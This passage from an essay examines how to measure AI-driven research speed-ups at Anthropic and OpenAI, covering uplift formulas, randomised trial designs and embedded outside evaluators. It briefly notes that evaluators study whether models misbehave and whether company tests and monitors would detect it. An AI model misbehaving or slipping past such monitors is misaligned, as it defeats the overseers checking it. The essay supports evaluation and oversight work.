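Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

In Ana's example, this is like cutting the time for checks from four hours to one, which turns no gain into a 1.6-fold gain. The saving is real only if the shorter checks still catch the mistakes that matter. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is somewhat reassuring. But reversals don't capture every defect, and the researchers did not measure what the extra code was worth.

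Automated review may not relieve the people who remain responsible for the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI for code reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up with reviews. This is only a correlation, and teams with the heaviest review load may have been the first to adopt the tools. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and missed the rest.

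Organisations that develop AI seem to face the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others. The median gap was about eight percentage points, but it disappeared when contributors had equal weight. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic.

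Review is only one of the steps between writing code and producing something useful. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

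| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and people's effort at the next. At zero, extra AI output would be useless without extra human effort, so 0.25 means AI output is a poor replacement for the human work that follows. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps overall but no increase in their total use during the first three months.

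AI research may lose less of the gain between writing code and getting a result. Ana's data-cleaning script never needs a public release, and she may throw it away after one experiment. The GitHub study excludes most software that companies use only internally, which would include much of a frontier developer's research code. But research also has stages after coding, including waiting for chips and deciding whether to believe a result, and a test that stops at working code leaves these out.

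Tests of AI working alone can therefore understate or overstate the gain to human-AI teams, depending on the task. A test that requires the AI to complete a whole research project can miss a large gain to people who supply the judgement the AI lacks. On short, tidy tasks, a high score can suggest a gain that disappears when people review the work.

### What eight times the code could mean

Companies could try to estimate the gain from work that people and AI have done together. The best-known figure of this kind comes from Anthropic, which says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

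In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold figure to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic. The estimate is his own, and others at METR disagree with it. He began with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa assumed that this share was half and that AI did nothing for their other work. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or 2.83. The formula allows for bottlenecks, because doubling the code alone multiplies output by only 1.41, while doubling both inputs doubles it.

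The uplift estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of time researchers spent coding. Kwa used one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The same formula would give an uplift of 2 if researchers had spent a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

Kwa varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other research work, and calculated how much faster people must have been coding to produce eight times as much. Surprisingly, the result depends much less on this elasticity than the GitHub study's result does.

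| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time elsewhere. They can then produce eight times the code only if they write it extremely fast, which leaves them a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel out, partly by coincidence. Near an elasticity of 1, the change in uplift is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the factor by which code output grows. That expression is zero when M is about 7.4, which is close to eight.

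The calculation is weaker in assuming that a line of code from 2026 is as valuable as one from 2024, and Kwa gives several reasons why that may be wrong. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers his estimate of uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten programmers who did tasks under both conditions wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.2 and 2.6. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

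Researchers may also use AI to write code that barely matters. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build tools that they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project. People may do this because working with AI is fun, and METR's 2025 study, in which AI slowed developers down, showed that they can misjudge whether it saves time.

Other considerations raise the estimate. If AI made non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, the basic figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa also doubts that wordier code explains most of the eightfold rise in code per person. In late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times its old level, and he doesn't think newer models are much wordier. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely.

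In the GitHub results, developers' lines of code rose 17.3-fold, which would imply an uplift of about 4.2 by the same formula, but their releases rose only 1.3-fold. Releases are a crude measure, and each one may contain more than before. Still, the gap is large enough that an uplift below 2 at Anthropic seems more plausible than Kwa allows.

### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

Researchers who are 2.5 times as productive don't make AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes a rough conversion:

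pace of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power fixed, Kwa's researcher uplift figure of 2.83 would make research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Kwa's central figure of 2.5 would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would require a researcher uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

Unlike Kwa, Greenblatt then converts the pace of research into an overall pace of AI progress. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research on better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly provide. If research moves 1.77 times as fast, overall progress moves 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5, times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 5.3.

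These exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also considers either 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible for researchers' share, with computing power making up the rest, and the answer depends heavily on which value is used.

| Exponent for researchers | Pace of research at an uplift of 2.83 | Overall pace at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 1.7 times | 3.7 |
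| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 21 |

The uplift needed to double the overall pace of progress also depends on how much of that progress comes from algorithms and how much from computing power. In the example in Anthropic's policy, each contributes a threefold gain per year, so they count equally. With equal shares and an exponent of 0.55, doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 7.4.

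Anthropic's conclusions about its threshold are therefore compatible with a large gain to its researchers. In April 2026, it wrote that Mythos Preview's effect was "well short" of a sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress, and that the acceleration was mainly in engineering. In August, it again judged that it had not reached a doubling, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. In November, it told investors it had determined that it met the threshold, partly because of what it expected from future models.

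Kwa isn't reassured by an uplift below the threshold. On his reading of Greenblatt's formula, Anthropic would reach a doubling only when AI had automated more than 90% of coding. Computing power would also have grown by then, and that growth doesn't count as AI's contribution. If computing power rose eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be about 5.1 times as fast under the formula (8^0.45 × 2), although AI accounted for only a doubling. The formula leaves out the possibility that discoveries get harder to make, so actual progress might speed up less.

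Greenblatt also objects to Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would require an uplift roughly ten times what it observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold gain from its staff poll, the required uplift would be fortyfold. On Greenblatt's main assumptions, a fortyfold uplift would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Even with the exponent of 0.3, it would more than double the pace. Anthropic may have a different model of progress or may not have meant the fourfold figure literally, and Redwood Research asks it to explain which.

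Greenblatt doubts the fourfold figure mainly because "productivity" could mean many things. Working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, is worth much more than having four times as many staff, since four people can't think through one problem four times as fast. It is also different from a fourfold speed-up on this week's tasks, some of which people would have skipped without AI. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's staff have gained as much as if they worked 1.55 times as fast. If he believed the gain was fourfold in this sense, he would cut his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3.

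According to Anthropic's June article, respondents estimated their output compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway, so their estimates should exclude some of the extra, less valuable tasks. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat below fourfold.

Under Kwa's formula, if researchers spent half their time coding and AI didn't help with the rest, an uplift of 1.55 would mean that the eightfold increase in code was worth only a 2.4-fold increase (1.55²), so each new line was worth about 30% of an old one. For an uplift of 4 with the same share of time spent coding, each new line would have to be worth as much as an old one, and AI would also have to double researchers' output on everything other than code. A test of the model working alone doesn't measure the value of the extra code or how much AI helps researchers with other work.

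## Which trial designs could work?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up a frontier company's research. METR spent 11 weeks on internal data, staff polls and about 15 interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In the October polls, staff reported an average gain of about twelvefold, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

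METR doesn't appear to have run a randomised trial as part of this work, so we don't know how much of the twelvefold gain is real. Even a rough trial would help, because the range of plausible answers is so wide. Several designs avoid some of the obstacles but usually make another one worse.

| Design | What it measures | What it makes easier | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trial at higher pay | Speed over a few days | Finding willing people, meeting a deadline | Capturing long projects |
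| Fixed tasks | Speed and quality on set work | Comparing the two arms | Keeping the work realistic |
| Randomising people instead of tasks | A person's whole output | Measuring value | Detecting modest gains |
| Staggered access to a new model | The gain from one release | Keeping everyone's existing tools | Detecting a small gain |
| Previous model as the control, after the full rollout | The gain from one release, after practice | Allowing for learning | Persuading people to go back |
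| Random withdrawal of AI for a month, with compensation | The worth of AI in real work | Getting honest valuations | Limiting lost output |
| Trials twice a year | The errors in surveys and automated tests | Escaping release deadlines | Keeping results current |

METR proposed the first three designs and raised the idea of actually taking AI away for a month. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested staggered access, and the organiser of Active Site's biology trial proposed the twice-yearly trials in an essay for METR.

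### Shorter trials, fixed tasks and separate groups

METR hopes more people would follow the rules in a short, intensive trial, particularly if it paid more than the $50 an hour METR offered in its second trial. Money would matter less inside a frontier company, where an hour of a researcher's time costs about $960. Even so, Ana's manager might lend her for three days but not for a month. A three-day trial can also finish before almost any release, though it leaves out most of the dead ends and changes of direction in research.

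In METR's trials, programmers chose their own tasks and could hold back those they didn't want to do without AI. Experimenters can prevent this by assigning fixed tasks. For example, they could write two equally hard tasks, one about cleaning data and one about finding a bug in a training run. Half of the participants would do the first with AI and the second without, and the other half would do the reverse. Nobody would see the same task twice, and the experimenters could compare both speed and quality.

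The drawback of set tasks is that they aren't the company's real work, so the company loses what participants in both arms would otherwise have produced. Readers may also doubt that the tasks resemble research. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that several organisations could build a shared library of tasks, and one proposed testing draft tasks on AI agents to find faults cheaply. Frontier companies could share tasks that use small public models, but are unlikely to share ones that depend on secret code. Set tasks therefore seem best suited to trials of a few days, when little output is lost and the tasks would be artificial anyway.

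Randomising people, so that each participant always or never uses AI, comes much closer to measuring a value gain. If Ana is assigned AI, she can rearrange her whole month around it, for example by building tools instead of explaining odd results, and judges can compare everything she produced with a month's work by someone without AI.

Assigning each researcher to work only with or only without AI can greatly reduce a trial's statistical power. Suppose 40 researchers do four week-long tasks each, and half of the variation in times comes from differences between researchers (s = 1 and b = 0.5 in the earlier formulas). If 20 of them always use AI and 20 never do, the smallest speed-up that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is a factor of about 2. If everyone works under both conditions, it is about 1.37. This difference disappears if forecasts of task length already account for most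 of the differences between researchers, as they seem to have done in METR's first trial.

### Giving out a new model in random order

Companies often can't give a new model to everyone at once. The expert who suggested staggered access pointed out that a trial then takes little extra effort, because the company was going to release the model in phases anyway. Suppose a lottery picks 10 of a company's 20 research teams to get the model on 1 March, and the rest get it on 29 March. For those four weeks, the waiting teams serve as the control arm and keep all their existing tools. The security team may also prefer a slow start, since fewer people use the model while it is barely tested.

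The lottery is essential because managers would otherwise give the model first to the keenest users or the most urgent projects, which would create a selection effect. Paskov and colleagues accept that the rollout order can be nearly as good as random if it depends on something like server capacity and not on who the users are, but a company that controls its own rollout has little reason not to use a lottery.

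Staggered access measures only the gain over the previous model. If that gain is 7/6, as in Ana's case, a trial at a single release would need 660 researchers per arm (s = 1). But because nobody gives anything up, the company could repeat the lottery at every release and combine the results. Five trials with 132 researchers per arm would together have the same chance of detecting an average gain of 7/6. The company would have to wait until the fifth release for an answer, and results from the first four weeks with a model probably understate what people can do with it after practice.

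A company can make the same comparison after everyone has learned to use the new model, by moving a random group back to the old one. This avoids measuring people while they are still learning, but the people moved back lose a tool they rely on, and some will refuse to switch.

### Paying people to give up AI for a month

In its survey of technical workers, METR asked how much people would give up to keep their AI tools for one month. The median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because some people gave answers above 100% of their estimated pay. It suggests giving the answers real consequences by taking away respondents' AI for a month with some probability.

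A company could use a standard method from experimental economics to decide which researchers give up AI for a month. Ana, a researcher, names the smallest payment she would accept for doing so, and the company then draws an offer at random. If the offer is below her price, she keeps AI. If it is at or above her price, a coin toss decides whether she takes the money and loses AI or keeps AI without payment. Ana can't gain by naming a false price, because her answer affects only which offers she accepts. Among researchers who accept, the coin toss creates two comparable groups, and judges can compare their work after a month.

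The payments might be affordable. At the base salaries reported for AI researchers at OpenAI, 29% of a month's pay is roughly $6,000 to $17,000. For 20 people, that is $120,000 to $330,000, far less than the $1.5 million of output they would lose if AI doubled their productivity. But frontier researchers might ask for much more, because they could lose a bonus or their place on an important project after one bad month.

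People who value AI most will tend to name the highest prices for giving it up and so keep it, which means the trial will miss many of the people METR's second trial missed. But the experimenters would know how highly those people value AI, and could check whether the measured gain rises with the price. METR also notes that an employee's price may be far from AI's worth to the company, because the employer gets most of the benefit, and suggests asking employers for a price too.

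### Forty researchers, four tasks each

A crossover trial with week-long tasks looks like the best compromise for measuring a large speed-up. Suppose a company recruits 40 researchers. Each researcher's manager picks four tasks from the team's existing plan that should take about a week each without AI. Managers pick the tasks so that participants can't hold back the ones they dread doing without AI. Participants forecast how long each task will take, and the experimenters match the four tasks into two pairs of similar length. For each pair, the experimenters toss a coin to decide which task the researcher does with AI.

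In one design that could work, each researcher does two tasks with AI and two without, in random order, with a fixed allowance of chips and the same version of the model throughout. Judges who don't know which tasks involved AI check that the finished work meets a standard set in advance. The company also records how much planned work never entered the trial. METR's second trial did not measure this directly.

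The trial budgets four weeks per person, or 160 researcher-weeks. To analyse it, the experimenters take each researcher's average log time without AI and subtract the average with AI. If one person's log times have a variance of 0.5, each average of two tasks has a variance of 0.25, and the difference between them has a variance of 0.5. The standard error across 40 people is:

√(0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.112

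The smallest speed-up the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is then:

e^(2.8 × 0.112) ≈ 1.37

| True speed-up | Chance of detecting it | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 37% | 0.96 to 1.5 |
| 1.37 | 80% | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| 2 | Over 99% | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| 4 | Over 99% | 3.2 to 5.0 |

The trial would probably not detect a speed-up of 1.2. But it is far more likely to detect a speed-up than the earlier trial, in which 40 researchers each did one four-week project. That trial used the same 160 researcher-weeks and had only a 59% chance of detecting a doubling of speed.

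The variance of 0.5 is a guess, between the 0.38 and 0.64 implied by METR's two trials, whose tasks were much shorter. If week-long research tasks have a variance of 1, the smallest detectable speed-up rises to about 1.56. Even at a variance of 0.5, about one in six tasks without AI would take more than twice as long as a typical one, so the company should allow at least six weeks and record any unfinished task as taking at least that long.

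Experimenters should choose tasks by how long the tasks take without AI. If AI really makes Anthropic's staff 12 times as fast, a task that now takes them a week would take a control researcher 12 weeks.

Such a trial could settle the argument over the staff polls, at least for week-long tasks. Ten researchers would almost certainly be enough to distinguish a twelvefold speed-up from a fourfold one.

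The trial could also inform Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the overall pace requires a researcher uplift of at least 3.7, even with the largest share he considers for researchers. If the trial measured a speed-up of 2, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.5, AI's help to researchers would probably not be enough to double the pace. A measured speed-up of 6 would be a strong reason to investigate. Neither result would be conclusive, because a speed-up on planned tasks differs from researcher uplift.

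The trial would not show whether the pace had doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR based that judgement on more than researchers' speed. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. A trial could test that attribution. If researchers were only 1.2 times as fast with AI, it would be hard to see how AI could explain most of a doubling.

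To test for OpenAI's High threshold, a trial would have to give the control arm the tools of 2024, and comparing AI with human assistants would take many more people. No uplift trial could show whether AI can replace researchers altogether or what the next model will do.

### Who would run it?

A developer could run the whole trial itself, but outsiders would have to trust a company with a stake in the result. An outside evaluator is more independent but may have little control over what it publishes. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

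One compromise is to use embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Both companies have since begun using embedded evaluators, with quite different scopes.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's assessment of research speed was separate from this programme and had begun well before the commitment.

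In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations will study whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect it. None of the announced assessments measures researcher uplift.

Critics say the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat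 Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment.

These limits would matter in a trial because the evaluators would need to question all 40 participants and see usage logs to check that nobody in the control arm used AI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A trial would need broader terms, or a result based only on logs and finished work.

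Time is less of a problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which is long enough for the forty-researcher protocol and the judging. The six weeks described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* would be too short to complete both.

The evaluators' interests also matter. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, AI companies give it access to models and credit for using them.

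It would make sense for the developer and outside evaluators to split the work. The developer would supply the researchers, the chips and most of the judges, because few outsiders can assess its secret research. The evaluators would do the random assignment, hold the analysis plan, run the analysis and regrade a random sample of the researchers' work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators who try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. A trial fits that approach well, since evaluators could use it to test a claim such as "this model speeds up our researchers by less than a factor of three".

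### Registration and publication

Before randomisation begins, the experimenters should register a plan that names the main outcome, the eligible tasks and the analysis. If the plan contains secrets, the evaluators can keep a sealed, dated copy. The organiser of the biology trial also found registered predictions very useful, because they showed how much the result surprised people. The company could also register how it would respond to the results, including the speed-up at which it would tighten security. The organiser argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

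Kelly and colleagues propose four levels of openness. At the first, experimenters say which good practices they followed. At the second, they share their plans, data and code. At the third, an independent party checks that the plan predates the data and that the code produces the reported results. At the fourth, researchers repeat the analysis or the trial itself. Kelly and colleagues think the strength of a claim should depend on the level it reaches. The checks are worth doing because, according to evidence Kelly and colleagues cite, about a quarter of articles contain serious coding errors even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

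Medicine has had reporting standards for decades. CONSORT, the main one for randomised trials, has an extension for clinical trials of AI that adds 14 items, including which version of the system people used. Reports of uplift trials are often much vaguer. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that readers of system cards may not even be able to tell whether participants had a day or a week.

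A company can't publish everything about a trial of secret research. Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. The public could see the design, the number of participants and dropouts, and the estimate with its interval, and the evaluators could also see the tasks and the logs.

METR's work at Anthropic shows why a company running a trial should agree to this beforehand. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to achieve it.

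That is a fair reason to hide the tasks but a weaker one to hide the result, since a rival learns little about how to speed up its own research from an interval of 1.6 to 2.5. But KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of acceleration. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so even one number might have mattered commercially. The contract should therefore guarantee, before anyone knows the estimate, that it will be published.

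### Results about an old model

A serious problem with all these trials is that the results may arrive too late, when researchers no longer use the model tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even tests on the final version before release come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise during internal use. A result that comes months later can hardly help developers decide whether to give staff the model.

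The organiser of the biology trial proposes the best design. Developers would keep using quick tests at every release, and a trial perhaps twice a year would show how far to trust those tests. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government AI safety institutes could run them.

For AI research, the same trials could correct staff surveys. Suppose staff report a speed-up of 4 times in January, and a trial with the same people measures 2 times. In July they report 12 times, and the trial measures 3.5 times. In both cases, the measured speed-up is close to the square root of the reported one. If staff report 20 times in October, the company can estimate the real speed-up at about 4.5 times without waiting for another trial. It could also estimate speed-ups from automated test scores this way, until models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement.

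METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys about uplift. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. METR would like to repeat its survey inside major AI companies, and participants in a trial there could answer the same questions.

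The correction could still fail. Two trials are too few to establish a rule, especially when each speed-up is uncertain by about 25% either way. The relationship between staff estimates and trial results may also change with the next kind of tool. Staff may lower their estimates once they hear that the last ones were too high, as METR suspects its own employees did. The old correction would then be too large. To test the correction, the company could use each survey to predict the next trial's result, register the prediction before the trial, and compare the two afterwards.

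The organiser also limits the proposal to decisions that a company can largely reverse, and suggests continuous trials if the evidence has to stay current. A company could spread the forty-researcher protocol over six months, with about seven participants starting each month on the newest model. The results would be more current, but seven participants would provide little evidence about any one model.

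METR expects that trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because the extra effort of doing the same tasks without it will grow. A company that wants to check its survey results against work done without AI can probably do so more cheaply now than in two years.
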